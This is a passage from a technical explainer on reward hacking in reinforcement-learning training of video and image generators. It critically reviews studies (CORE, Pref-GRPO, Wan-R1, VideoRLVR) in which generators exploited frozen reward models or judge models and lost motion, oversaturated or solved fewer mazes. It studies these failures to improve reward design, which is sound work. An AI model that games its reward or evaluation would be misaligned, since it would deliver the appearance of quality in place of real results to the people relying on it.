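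The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, at a higher rate than a, the corresponding rate for the gold score. Gao and colleagues attribute this difference to the independent noise described above, which reduces the gain without reversing it. They expect most of the decline, and so most of b, to come from outputs unlike those on which the proxy was trained. For example, if longer answers in the training data are usually better, the proxy may reward length even where it no longer helps, and optimisation then leads to those answers.

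*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model, when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) studies how the best limit on KL divergence depends on the number of human comparisons used to train the reward model.

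All these curves come from language models. The gold model also makes the problem somewhat easier than it is in practice, because it leaves out cases where human raters choose something they do not really want.

### When clips no longer resemble the reward model's training data

A reward model learns from a particular set of clips. Optimisation changes what the generator produces, so the reward model gradually has to score clips unlike any it was trained on. This is called distribution shift. The reward model still scores these clips, but its training did not tie those scores to quality.

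In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) examined this process in Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B, a small open video generator. They trained a latent reward model on the VideoDPO preference pairs, froze it, and optimised the generator against it. Unlike GRPO, which receives only each clip's final score, their method calculates how each number in the latent affects the score and passes this gradient back through the last denoising step into the generator's weights.

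When the reward was the only term in the objective, it reached about 0.95 out of a maximum of 1 within about 20 updates. The videos began to blur around step 15, showed grid-like patterns by step 24, and had collapsed by step 100. The researchers then added an anchor, an ordinary flow-matching loss on real videos that keeps the generator close to its original training. This slowed the decline.

| Step | Reward | Score of real clips | Score of generated clips | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
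|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 0.551 | 0.666 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 0.554 | 0.753 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 0.540 | 0.781 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

The reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742 while dynamic degree fell from 68.06 to 27.78. If dynamic degree was measured on the 72 test clips that Su and colleagues mention elsewhere, the number of clips with substantial motion fell from 49 to 20. Subject consistency improved, as expected when less moves. The scores of real clips barely changed, so the scorer had not drifted much and the higher reward came mainly from changes in the generated clips.

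Su and colleagues also compared the reward model's features for real and generated clips. At the start of training, the typical distance between neighbouring generated clips was 1.16 times that between real clips. By step 1,000 it had fallen to 0.74 times, so the generated clips were more tightly clustered than the real ones. In a larger sample from a run with a frozen reward, only 1.3% of a clip's nearest neighbours came from the other group, real or generated. The generated clips lay beyond the high-scoring end of the real ones, in a region where the reward model had no training examples.

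Su and colleagues conclude that distribution shift is the central cause of the hacking. The unanchored run supports this well, since the preference data is unlikely to have taught the reward model to score blur and grids highly. But the anchored run may have lost motion because the reward model learned from its own data to score stiller clips higher. Preference models often do this, and training on VideoDPO pairs had already reduced motion in VideoCrafter2. In that case, the generator could lose motion even while its clips still resembled the reward model's training data. Generated clips also scored above real ones before training began, so their higher score is not in itself a sign of shift.

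The paper's figures for step 500 conflict. The table above, which comes from the diagnosis of the anchored run, gives a dynamic degree of 54.17 and imaging quality of 67.07. A later comparison of training methods also reports a frozen reward at step 500, but gives 67.06 and 60.01. The table therefore shows clips that have lost motion and kept their image quality, while the later comparison shows the reverse. These cannot be the same checkpoint measured in the same way. They probably come from different runs, but the paper does not say so, and its appendix gives a third value for dynamic degree, 68.1, with the same imaging quality as the later comparison. The appendix also describes the anchored reward as having no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates, which fits poorly with the steady rise in the table.

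Both accounts show that optimising a frozen reward damaged the clips, but they do not establish which quality declines first or how reliably a given amount of training produces a given decline. Su and colleagues address the damage by repeatedly retraining the reward model on the generator's latest clips.

### When scores nearly tie

GRPO can amplify small reward errors because it divides each clip's difference from the group's mean score by the group's standard deviation. If four clips score 0.79, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the mean is 0.80 and the standard deviation is about 0.007, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 would produce the same advantages.

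Dividing by a group's standard deviation changes how much the group counts compared with others, but not how much of the variation within it is error. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.01. In a group where true quality has a standard deviation of 0.10, error accounts for about 1% of the variance in scores. In a group of nearly equal clips, where true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.005, error accounts for 80%. After normalisation, both groups influence the update about equally.

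Random errors partly cancel over many prompts, but consistent ones do not. If slightly stronger colours reliably earn an extra 0.01 of reward, every group of videos with nearly tied scores pushes the generator towards stronger colours. A bias too small to matter in a single comparison can therefore change the style of all the outputs.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this effect an illusory advantage. They trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with eight images per prompt. When the reward was HPSv2, a version of the preference model HPS, the score kept rising, but the images became severely oversaturated and their quality began to collapse around step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images more gradually became unnaturally dark. Wang and colleagues note that HPSv2 scores differed less among images for the same prompt than UnifiedReward scores did, which fits the earlier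 collapse with HPSv2. But the two reward models differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone cannot show that near ties caused the earlier collapse.

Their alternative replaces scores with win rates. A reward model compares every pair of images in the group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

win rate = number of wins / (group size − 1)

The researchers also ran a version that kept UnifiedReward and only converted its scores into win rates, to separate the effect of win rates from that of the new reward model. UniGenBench, their own benchmark, measures how well images follow detailed prompts. PickScore is a preference model that none of the runs used as a reward.

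| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from a pairwise reward model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 |

Converting the scores into win rates greatly reduced the dark style in the sample images, which supports the view that the form of the reward matters. But it accounted for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on UniGenBench over training on scores. Most of the gain came with the pairwise reward model, which may simply be more accurate.

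Wang and colleagues' explanation is also incomplete. They argue that win rates help because they are more spread out than scores, but Pref-GRPO divides win rates by their standard deviation too. Four images with a clear order have win rates of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, which become advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. A nearly tied group therefore still has about as much influence as any other. Win rates do remove the size of the gaps between scores, so overrating an image by more no longer gives it a larger advantage, but they cannot correct a reward model that consistently picks the wrong image.

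In another test, Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the comparisons during training, and the UniGenBench score fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. This shows that the method tolerates random mistakes, but reward hacking usually exploits consistent ones. The comparisons also increased the time needed to calculate rewards, from 3 to 7 seconds per step with eight images per group and from 5 to 22 seconds with 16.

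Normalisation can also protect against a bad reward. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models that take images and write text. One deliberately extreme reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. They compared GRPO with RLOO, a related method that subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts but does not divide by the standard deviation. A stronger model judged 48–53% of outputs to be reward hacking after GRPO, compared with 67–68% after RLOO.

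Suppose one of eight answers contains the phrase. RLOO gives it an advantage of 6, whereas GRPO gives it about 2.65, the maximum for a group of eight. Yao and colleagues suggest that the smaller advantage slows the exploitation, although the two methods also differ in other ways. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which shrinks large differences and enlarges small ones. This helps when the reward model's errors are rare and large, but does harm when they are frequent and small. A preference model that scores eight similar clips from one prompt is more likely to make small errors.

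### Is video easier to exploit than text?

Su and colleagues argue that latent video is especially easy to exploit. Its values are continuous, so training can raise the score by changing many of them slightly, whereas a language model has to replace whole words or parts of words. The gradient from a latent reward model also reaches the generator through only one denoising step, with no decoder in between.

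In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that a reward reduces everything people value in an output to one number, so very different outputs can receive the same score. They hold that images and video lose more in this reduction than text does, which leaves more ways for a poor output to score well.

An 81-frame clip at 832 × 480 pixels, the format Su and colleagues used for evaluation, contains about 97 million colour values. If an invisible change to each value added a billionth of a point to the reward, the total would rise by almost 0.1. That would easily decide which of two nearly tied clips training reinforces.

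However, neither argument is based on a measured comparison between video and text. Su and colleagues tested only a video generator, and the survey's claim of greater information loss is part of its theory. Yao and colleagues measured hacking in models that take images as input but produce text.

The number of possible outputs is also a weak argument by itself, because a 1,000-token text has an astronomically large number of possible versions too, and Gao and colleagues found clear over-optimisation there. The training method's ability to find changes that exploit the reward model matters more. A gradient through the reward model shows how to adjust millions of values at once. GRPO uses only the scores of a few samples per prompt, so it finds useful changes only when random noise in the sampler produces them. Two of the three reasons Su and colleagues give, the missing decoder and the short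 gradient path, do not apply to a generator trained with GRPO on decoded frames.

The speed of collapse in different experiments loosely fits the claim about continuous values. The unanchored video run began to blur after about 15 updates, and FLUX, which also works on continuous latents, began to collapse after about 160 steps. Janus-Pro, which builds images from discrete tokens, took about 1,200 steps in the experiments by Hong and colleagues. However, these runs used different rewards, training methods and settings, and a step does not represent the same amount of change in each.

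A fair test could repeat the gold-and-proxy experiment for text and video, starting with equally accurate proxies, and compare how much gold score each generator gains or loses for the same increase in proxy score. KL divergence would be a poor basis for the comparison, since Gao and colleagues found that even reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling reach similar results at very different KL divergences. Without such a comparison, the rapid collapse in the unanchored run is stronger evidence about training through a latent reward model's gradients than about video in general.

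## Does checking the path train a better maze solver than asking a judge model?

A maze has a known solution, so a developer can train the same generator on either kind of reward and measure which one helped. Liu, Zhang and colleagues did this in their March 2026 Wan-R1 study. Before reinforcement learning, their generator followed the correct path exactly in a third of the regular test mazes. Training on a judge model's scores lowered that share to a ninth, while training on a reward computed from the ball's path through the maze raised it to 61%.

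The difference is too large to dismiss, but it could have several causes. The judge was a small model and apparently wasn't given the correct path, and the main measure of success was also part of the reward that did better.

### The mazes

The puzzles come from a benchmark called VR-Bench. Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning via Video*, built it from 7,920 computer-generated mazes of five types:

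- Regular mazes are grids of corridors between walls.
- Irregular mazes have curved paths.
- 3D mazes consist of stacked platforms joined by ladders.
- Trapfields are open grids in which the ball must avoid marked squares.
- Sokoban puzzles require the ball to push a box onto a target, without pulling it.

Each type has three levels of difficulty and several visual styles. A program finds the shortest path by breadth-first search, which checks every position one step from the start, then every position two steps away, and so on. A second program turns the solution into an eight-second clip. The generator receives a picture of the unsolved maze and a prompt that describes the movement, such as a red circle sliding along the white path and stopping on a green square. The prompt also prohibits visual glitches and changes to the maze.

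Wan and colleagues used these clips to fine-tune Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, an open generator with 5 billion parameters. They trained a separate model for each maze type with LoRA, a method that freezes the network and trains small added matrices. The original generator never followed a shortest path exactly. After SFT, the models did so in 33.3% of regular mazes and 65.3% of 3D mazes. The SFT baseline in the Wan-R1 study has the same figures, so Liu and colleagues probably took them from the earlier work.

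Both groups also used the name Wan-R1. Wan and colleagues used it first, for their SFT model. The Wan-R1 weights on Hugging Face are also SFT models, according to their model card, so they don't help check the reinforcement-learning results. Below, Wan-R1 means the model that Liu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning.

### From a tracked path to a reward

The path-based reward uses the ball's tracked positions. If VR-Bench's tracker loses the ball, it reuses the last position it found. The evaluation compares the ball's path with the correct one at equal distances along the route, so the ball's speed doesn't affect the comparison.

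Suppose the correct path has n steps. Let vⱼ be the correct position at step j and uⱼ the position in the generated clip. The function I(uⱼ = vⱼ) is 1 if the two agree and 0 otherwise. Exact match multiplies these values over the whole path:

exact match = I(u₁ = v₁) · I(u₂ = v₂) · … · I(uₙ = vₙ)

One wrong step makes the product 0. Precision gives partial credit:

precision = (1/n) · Σⱼ [I(u₁ = v₁) · … · I(uⱼ = vⱼ)]

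The product for step j is 1 only if that step and every earlier one are correct, so precision is the share of the path that the ball completes before its first error.

Maze fidelity measures whether the background stays the same. For each of M sampled frames, a program counts the background pixels that differ from the first frame by more than a set threshold. If cᵢ of the Nᵢ pixels compared in frame i have changed, then

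fidelity = (1/M) · Σᵢ (1 − cᵢ/Nᵢ)

Liu and colleagues combined the three measures with fixed weights:

reward = 0.3 · exact match + 0.5 · precision + 0.2 · fidelity

If the ball takes 7 of 10 steps correctly before its first error and the clip has a fidelity of 0.95, the reward is 0.3 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.7 + 0.2 · 0.95 = 0.54. The table gives the reward for this clip and four others on the same ten-step maze.

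| Clip | Exact match | Precision | Fidelity | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole path correct | 1 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| First 9 steps correct | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| First 7 steps correct | 0 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Wrong from the first step | 0 | 0.0 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Nothing moves | 0 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

The tenth correct step adds 0.35, seven times as much as any earlier step, because it also earns the exact-match bonus. A still clip gets about 0.2, slightly more than a clip in which the ball starts in the wrong direction. This ranking would matter if the generator usually failed at the first step, but the SFT model got well past it in most mazes.

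The path reward gives no extra credit for reaching the goal. If the ball takes a wrong turn at step 8, then comes back and reaches the goal, it gets the same reward as if it had stopped at the wrong turn. VR-Bench measures arrival separately as the success rate, the share of clips in which the ball ends in the goal region. For those clips, it also measures how much longer the ball's path is than the shortest one.

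### Four versions of the same generator

Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL as the judge and described the rules of the maze in its prompt. Another run used exact match as the only reward. The results below are percentages.

| Reward | Exact match | Success rate | Precision | Extra path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 33.3 | 76.4 | 60.6 | 10.3 |
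| Judge model | 11.1 | 55.6 | 42.4 | 2.2 |
| Exact match alone | 58.3 | 75.0 | 79.3 | 4.4 |
| Combined reward | 61.1 | 75.0 | 78.6 | 5.2 |

Liu and colleagues do not name the maze type for this comparison, but its last row is identical to their main result for regular mazes. They label that row "precision and exact match", without fidelity, although the main result is supposed to use all three. The comparison therefore cannot show what fidelity contributed.

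All the exact-match and success figures are multiples of 1/72, which suggests a test set of 72 mazes. If so, and if every exact match also reached the goal, the percentages convert to these counts.

| Reward | Exact path | Reached goal another way | Did not reach goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 24 | 31 | 17 |
| Judge model | 8 | 32 | 32 |
| Exact match alone | 42 | 12 | 18 |
| Combined reward | 44 | 10 | 18 |

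The path-based rewards hardly changed how often the ball arrived, but more of the arrivals were by the shortest route, which is what these rewards were designed to reinforce. With the judge model, exact solutions fell by 16 and failures to arrive rose by 15.

The judge-trained model has the lowest extra path length, at 2.2%, but its solutions are probably not efficient, since only 8 of its 40 successful clips followed the correct path. Wan and colleagues saw balls break through walls in many generated clips, and such clips can still count as successes. A ball that cuts through a wall can travel less than the shortest legal distance, which could have offset the extra distance from detours into dead ends in the average.

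With 72 mazes, the standard error of a difference between two of these models is about 7 or 8 percentage points. The judge-trained model's loss of 22 points and the combined reward's gain of 28 are both more than three times that. But the standard error covers only chance differences between test mazes. Each reward has a single set of results, so it is unknown how much a second training run would differ.

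The combined reward solved two more mazes than exact match alone but had slightly lower precision. In the same study, changing only the KL penalty shifted the exact-match score by more than that. Exact match alone gained 25.0 points, about 90% of the combined reward's 27.8, although Liu and colleagues say it offers only limited improvement over SFT and negligible signal early in training.

A reward given only for complete solutions can work here because the SFT model already produces some. If it solved every maze with a probability of one third, a group of eight clips would contain both successes and failures about 96% of the time, and GRPO could learn from the difference. The real share of mixed groups must be lower, since some mazes are much easier than others. Liu and colleagues also say that precision alone substantially outperforms the sparse rewards, but they give no figures for precision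 alone in their comparison.

Exact match was both a reward and the test, so a model trained on it should improve on it, whereas the judge was given a broader question. The judge-trained model also did worse on that broader question, because its success rate fell by about 21 points and any reasonable reading of "solves the maze" includes reaching the goal. The overlap between reward and test is a more serious problem for the size of the path-based gain, because the outcome that the path-based reward did not cover stayed almost the same.

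### Where reinforcement learning helped

Liu and colleagues trained Wan-R1 on all five maze types with the combined reward. Each entry below gives the SFT model's percentage, then Wan-R1's.

| Maze type | Exact match | Success rate | Extra path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 33.3 → 61.1 | 76.4 → 75.0 | 10.3 → 5.2 |
| Irregular | 56.9 → 47.9 | 69.4 → 69.7 | 2.4 → 8.3 |
| 3D | 65.3 → 94.4 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 3.9 → 1.9 |
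| Trapfield | 38.9 → 90.3 | 100.0 → 100.0 | 3.9 → 2.4 |
| Sokoban | 4.2 → 30.6 | 69.4 → 68.1 | 10.2 → 16.9 |

The gains are 29.1 points on 3D mazes and 51.4 points on trapfields. In both, the SFT model already reached the goal every time, so the improvement is again in the route. Performance on Sokoban improved from a very low start, but successful paths became longer and the mazes changed more during the clips.

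Part of the trapfield gain may not come from better planning. In an open grid, a ball that has to move three squares right and two down can take ten equally short routes, but VR-Bench's solver draws only one. When a maze has several solution videos, the evaluation chooses among them by path length, which cannot distinguish routes of equal length. If the test mazes often have several shortest routes, Wan-R1 could raise its exact-match score by learning which one the solver tends to pick. The SFT model's successful paths were only 3.9% too long on average, so many of its inexact solutions must have been nearly as short as the official one.

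Performance on irregular mazes got worse on both exact match and path length. The 9-point drop is only slightly more than one standard error for 72 mazes, so it may be chance. The reported 47.9% is also impossible with 72 mazes, since 34 correct would give 47.2% and 35 would give 48.6%. Liu and colleagues may have used a different test set for this result or made a reporting error.

Their discussion of irregular mazes has other mistakes. They credit Wan-R1 with 68.4% precision on hard irregular mazes after training on easy ones, but in their results the SFT model scored 68.4% and Wan-R1 scored 51.6%. They also describe Wan-R1 as substantially better than the SFT model in a sampling experiment on irregular mazes, even with one attempt per maze, which conflicts with the main results.

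#### Harder mazes and new textures

Liu and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning teaches strategies that carry over to unfamiliar mazes. Their best evidence comes from models trained only on easy mazes and tested on harder ones. The table shows the models' exact-match scores on the hard level.

| Maze type | SFT on easy mazes | Reinforcement learning on easy mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 0.0 | 29.2 |
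| Irregular | 54.2 | 20.8 |
| 3D | 4.2 | 91.7 |
| Trapfield | 12.5 | 75.9 |
| Sokoban | 0.0 | 4.2 |

The 3D result is striking, and the trapfield result is also strong. The regular-maze baseline is suspiciously weak, because the SFT model was trained on easy mazes yet solved no easy maze exactly. On irregular mazes the result is again reversed, this time by 33 points, which is hard to attribute to chance.

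The evidence on new visual styles is unreliable. Liu and colleagues tested Wan-R1 on two styles that it had not seen in training, and its results for the two are identical for every maze type and measure. The SFT model's results differ widely between the same styles. On regular mazes, for example, it scored 1.4% exact match in one and 23.6% in the other, while Wan-R1 scored 31.9% in both. Most likely, someone copied one column into the other or tested the same style twice.

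Even taken at face value, the texture results are mixed. Wan-R1 scored 79.2% on 3D mazes, compared with 43.1% and 50.0% for the SFT model. But what Wan-R1 learned about trapfields depended heavily on how they looked. Its exact match on them fell from 90.3% in the familiar style to zero in the new ones, where the ball reached the goal in only 1.4% of clips. The SFT model reached it in 38.9% of clips in one of those styles.

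The ability to solve mazes exactly also transferred poorly between maze types. The model trained on 3D mazes solved 6.9% of irregular mazes exactly and no regular or Sokoban mazes. Liu and colleagues write that the trapfield model reached the goal every time in three other maze types, including 3D mazes. However, they list its success rate on 3D mazes as 73.6%, below the SFT model's 79.2%.

### Did the generator exploit the judge?

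Liu and colleagues call the result of the judge experiment reward hacking, but they report only that the solutions got worse. They don't report whether the judge's score rose, so two explanations are plausible.

One possibility is that the judge consistently overrated some kinds of wrong clip, and training made those clips more common. The other is that its scores had little to do with whether the path was right. GRPO would still have amplified small differences between those scores, and many such updates could have damaged a skill the generator had only recently learned. In that case, the judge's average score might not have risen.

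The examples favour the first explanation but do not settle it. In the main text, Liu and colleagues describe balls that move smoothly along wrong paths and receive high scores. In the appendix, the judge gave a perfect score of 1.0 to a clip with visible glitches, and its explanation said the clip had no glitches, noise or artifacts. There are no counts of how often the judge missed wrong solutions or flawed pictures. A high score for a bad clip proves that the judge made a mistake, but it takes more evidence to show that training exploited it.

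The wording of the judge's explanation suggests that the mistake may have come from its prompt. VR-Bench's prompt for video generators includes the instruction "No glitches, noise, or artifacts". If the judge's prompt contained the same list of rules, Qwen2.5-VL may have repeated the requirement as an observation. A different prompt might have avoided this error.

If training only reweighted clips that the SFT model could already produce, the fall in exact solutions would also suggest that the judge misranked these solutions by scoring them below the average clip. But training on noisy scores could reduce exact solutions even without such a misranking.

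Liu and colleagues could separate these explanations without further training by having the same judge score clips from the SFT model and the judge-trained model on the same mazes. Higher scores for the judge-trained model would show that it had learned to increase the judge's scores while solving fewer mazes. Roughly equal scores would point to an uninformative reward.

### Would a stronger judge have worked?

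Qwen2.5-VL-7B was a poor choice of judge for mazes. When Wan and colleagues asked it to solve them by listing the moves, it found the exact path in none of the regular mazes and in at most 1.4% of any other type. Checking a path is easier than finding one, since the judge only has to detect whether the ball crosses a wall or misses the goal. Still, a model that reads the layout this badly has little basis for judging whether a path is correct.

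General questions about a clip may not measure the solution well, even with a better judge. VR-Bench also has a vision-language model answer five yes-or-no questions about each clip, such as whether the motion is continuous, the maze stays stable and the path is sensible. On regular mazes, OpenAI's Sora-2 averaged 3.9 out of 5 but matched the shortest path exactly in only 1.4% of them. The SFT model matched it in 33.3%, yet its average score was only 0.3 points higher, at 4.2.

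The judge is not asked whether the path is the shortest, so its score is not wrong in itself. Wan and colleagues found that these scores agreed closely with human preferences across nine video generators. But GRPO depends on the judge ranking eight attempts by the same generator at the same maze, and agreement on generators' average quality does not show that the judge can do this.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested much stronger judges on individual clips in *VBVR-Pro*. They wrote a rule-based scorer for each of 100 visual reasoning tasks. Each scorer finds the relevant objects with conventional image processing, measures properties such as colour, position and number, and checks them against the known solution. Eight video generators attempted the tasks. Ten people rated every pair of clips for one example of each task, and Xu and colleagues compared the resulting preferences with those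 of the scorers and judges.

| Evaluator | Agreement with individual human votes |
|---|---|
| Other people | 0.77 |
| Rule-based scorers | just over 0.60 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.54 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.52 |

The rules beat GPT-5.5 by only about 6 points, a much smaller gap than the Wan-R1 comparison would suggest. Xu and colleagues also designed the scorers and calibrated the weights of their checks, which may have favored the rules. But the test may overstate how well the judges would work as sources of reward, since clips from different generators are probably easier to tell apart than several attempts by one generator.

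The judges' errors resemble the ones in the maze study. In a colour-mixing task, three strong judges each gave at least 0.80 out of 1 to a clip in which the ball had the wrong hue, while the scorer gave it 0.40. In another task, the generator changed circles that should have stayed the same, and judges gave scores such as 0.78 and 0.93. They also scored some correct work too low, giving a correctly completed pattern as little as 0.24.

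The judges were also inconsistent. Xu and colleagues ran six of them twice on the same videos at temperature 0, a setting meant to make output as repeatable as possible. Depending on the judge, 55–93% of the scores changed, by up to 0.22 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. The rule-based scorers gave the same result every time. For training, these random changes probably matter less than a consistent tolerance for wrong colours.

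The Wan-R1 comparison also gave the two scorers different information. The path-based reward had the correct solution and needed only to locate the ball. The judge apparently had only the clip and the rules, so it also had to solve the maze. Part of the path-based reward's apparent advantage may therefore come from having the solution rather than from using rules instead of a neural network. A fairer experiment would show a current judge the clip with the correct path drawn on the maze and ask whether the ball stayed on that path.

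No one appears to have published such a run or independently replicated the maze comparison. Liu and colleagues say they will release their code. Xu and colleagues report steady gains from using their scorers as rewards, even for generators already fine-tuned on their tasks. This supports the conclusion that a reward based on the known solution can train a better solver. The claim that judge models fail at this job still depends on one 7-billion-parameter model with one prompt.

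## How much partial credit does a verifiable reward need?

A sparse reward gives a clip credit only for a complete solution, while a dense reward also gives credit for partial progress, as precision did in the maze study. The sparse reward rewards exactly what the developer wants, but Liu and colleagues warn that exact match alone gives a negligible signal early in training, because few clips follow the whole correct path. Their generator already solved a third of the mazes before reinforcement learning began, and a generator that solved almost none would get even less signal.

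When all 16 clips in a group fail, or all succeed, their rewards are equal and the group gives GRPO no training signal. The advantage formula would give 0/0, so implementations such as the one in *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) add a small constant to the denominator, which makes every advantage 0.

If each clip succeeds independently with probability p, then

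P(no success in 16 clips) = (1 − p)¹⁶

At a success rate of 2.4%, the probability that a group of 16 clips contains no success is 0.976¹⁶, or about 0.68. A group would need 95 clips to have a 90% chance of containing at least one success. At a success rate of 66%, only about one group in 750 has identical rewards, nearly always because every clip succeeds.

At a 2.4% success rate, the remaining third of groups still contribute to training, because a single success among 16 clips gets an advantage of 3.87 and each failure gets −0.26. However, puzzles differ in difficulty, which leaves more groups without a success than the formula predicts. For example, a generator that solves 3% of puzzles 80% of the time and never solves the rest also has a 2.4% success rate, but at least 97% of its groups contain no success.

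### Puzzles with known solutions

Zhu and colleagues studied this problem with VideoRLVR, their method for training video generators on verifiable rewards. They used three kinds of puzzle:

- In Maze, the generator draws a path between opposite corners of a grid, which ranges from 7 × 7 to 21 × 21 cells.
- In FlowFree, it joins pairs of coloured dots with paths that do not overlap and together fill the board, which has between 5 × 5 and 8 × 8 cells.
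- In Sokoban, a player pushes one to three boxes onto targets.

A program produces a solution for every puzzle. For Maze, it searches for the shortest path. For FlowFree, it creates the solution first by finding a route that visits every cell once and cutting it into coloured segments, then shows the generator only the ends of each segment. For Sokoban, it searches through the possible positions of the player and boxes, and discards levels that it cannot solve within a set limit.

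Each move in a solution video takes exactly one frame, so a checker can read the clip as a series of board positions without working out where each move begins and ends. Each kind of puzzle has 10,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, in varied colours so that the generator cannot rely on one colour scheme.

Zhu and colleagues first trained Wan2.2-TI2V-5B on the solution videos for five epochs (passes through the data). They then ran GRPO for one epoch on all three kinds of puzzle together, with 16 clips per group. Each kind has its own reward, and the rewards don't need a common scale because GRPO compares only clips made for the same puzzle.

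### Scoring an incomplete solution

The three rewards are

Maze = connectivity × wall consistency

FlowFree = 0.15 · valid paths + 0.35 · endpoints kept + 0.30 · connected colours + 0.20 · cells filled

Sokoban = 0.5 · boxes on targets + 0.5 · legal transitions

Suppose one FlowFree clip scores 0.6 for valid paths, 1.0 for endpoints, 0.8 for connected colours and 0.9 for filled cells. Its dense reward is the weighted sum 0.09 + 0.35 + 0.24 + 0.18 = 0.86. A second clip scores 0.4, 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9, which gives 0.77. A sparse reward would be 0 for both clips because neither solves the puzzle, but the dense reward is higher for the first.

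The Sokoban reward includes legal transitions because the last frame can show every box on a target even if one jumped there. *Beyond the Last Frame* (2025) defines video reasoning tasks partly as those in which a solution's validity depends on the whole sequence, not on any single frame. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) cites a benchmark on which answers became more accurate while the frames leading to them remained inconsistent.

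Zhu and colleagues multiply the two parts of the maze reward, arguing that this separates good clips from bad ones more sharply than adding them would. The table compares the product with a simple average for four made-up clips.

| Clip | Connectivity | Wall consistency | Average | Product | Advantage from average | Advantage from product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct path | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.58 | +1.72 |
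| Reaches the goal through walls | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | +0.14 | −0.40 |
| Stops early, crosses walls | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.12 | −0.77 | −0.61 |
| Barely starts, crosses walls | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.08 | −0.95 | −0.71 |

Replacing the average with the product doubles the correct clip's lead over the second clip from 0.40 to 0.80, but GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which removes most of that difference, so the correct clip's advantage hardly changes. The more important change is that the second clip's reward falls from slightly above the group mean, where training would make cutting through walls more likely, to below it.

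This protection depends on a correct clip being in the group. Without one, the clip that cuts through walls has the highest product, and training reinforces it. Multiplication also makes the reward 0 whenever any part is 0, which could bring back the original problem on puzzles where most clips score 0 on at least one part. That would be a reason to add the parts for FlowFree and Sokoban, although Zhu and colleagues do not give it. They also report no run with an additive maze reward, so they support multiplying only by argument.

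### Results with and without partial credit

The table shows the percentage of test puzzles solved. The ten-epoch SFT model and the reinforcement-learning model both continue training from the five-epoch SFT model.

| Training | Maze | FlowFree | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 5 epochs | 66.1 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| SFT, 10 epochs | 69.0 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| SFT, 5 epochs, then dense rewards | 72.2 | 7.9 | 6.1 |

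Reinforcement learning more than tripled the number of solved FlowFree boards, from 24 to 79 out of 1,000, and roughly doubled the number of solved Sokoban levels. Longer SFT changed neither number by more than chance could explain. On Maze, longer SFT produced almost half as large a gain as reinforcement learning, and the 3.2-point difference between them is only about one and a half standard errors. The advantage of reinforcement learning over longer SFT is therefore clear on the two hard puzzles but uncertain on Maze. The comparison also does not equalise compute, and reinforcement learning has to generate 16 clips for every training puzzle.

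Even after training, the generator failed on more than 90% of the hard puzzles. Its FlowFree boards matched the stored solutions only slightly better on average. Their F1 score, which combines precision and recall over the coloured cells, rose from 42.4 to 44.0. The SFT model had probably come close to completing many of the newly solved boards.

Zhu and colleagues' results also include a model called Wan-R1, which solved 31.9% of the mazes and none of the other puzzles. This is the supervised model that Wan and colleagues trained for VR-Bench, not the reinforcement-learning model of the same name, so its low scores can't be used to compare VideoRLVR with the path-based training in the previous section.

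To test whether partial credit was necessary, Zhu and colleagues also trained with a reward of 1 for full success and 0 otherwise. They measured the success rate every 200 steps.

| Training steps | Maze | FlowFree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 67.2 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 68.9 | 2.5 |
| 600 | 70.1 | 2.4 |
| 800 | 71.5 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | 72.9 | 2.5 |

On Maze, the sparse reward did as well as the dense one, and the success rate was still rising when the run ended. On FlowFree, the sparse reward produced no improvement. If all the boards had been equally difficult, about a third of the groups would have contained a success, and 1,000 steps should have produced some improvement. This suggests that the few successes came mostly from a small set of easy boards. Zhu and colleagues write that sparse rewards also fail on Sokoban, but give no figures.

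Partial credit therefore helped where success was rare and had no visible benefit on Maze. The Maze comparison is approximate because Zhu and colleagues do not report whether the sparse and dense runs had the same number of steps or mix of puzzles.

### What partial credit can reward by mistake

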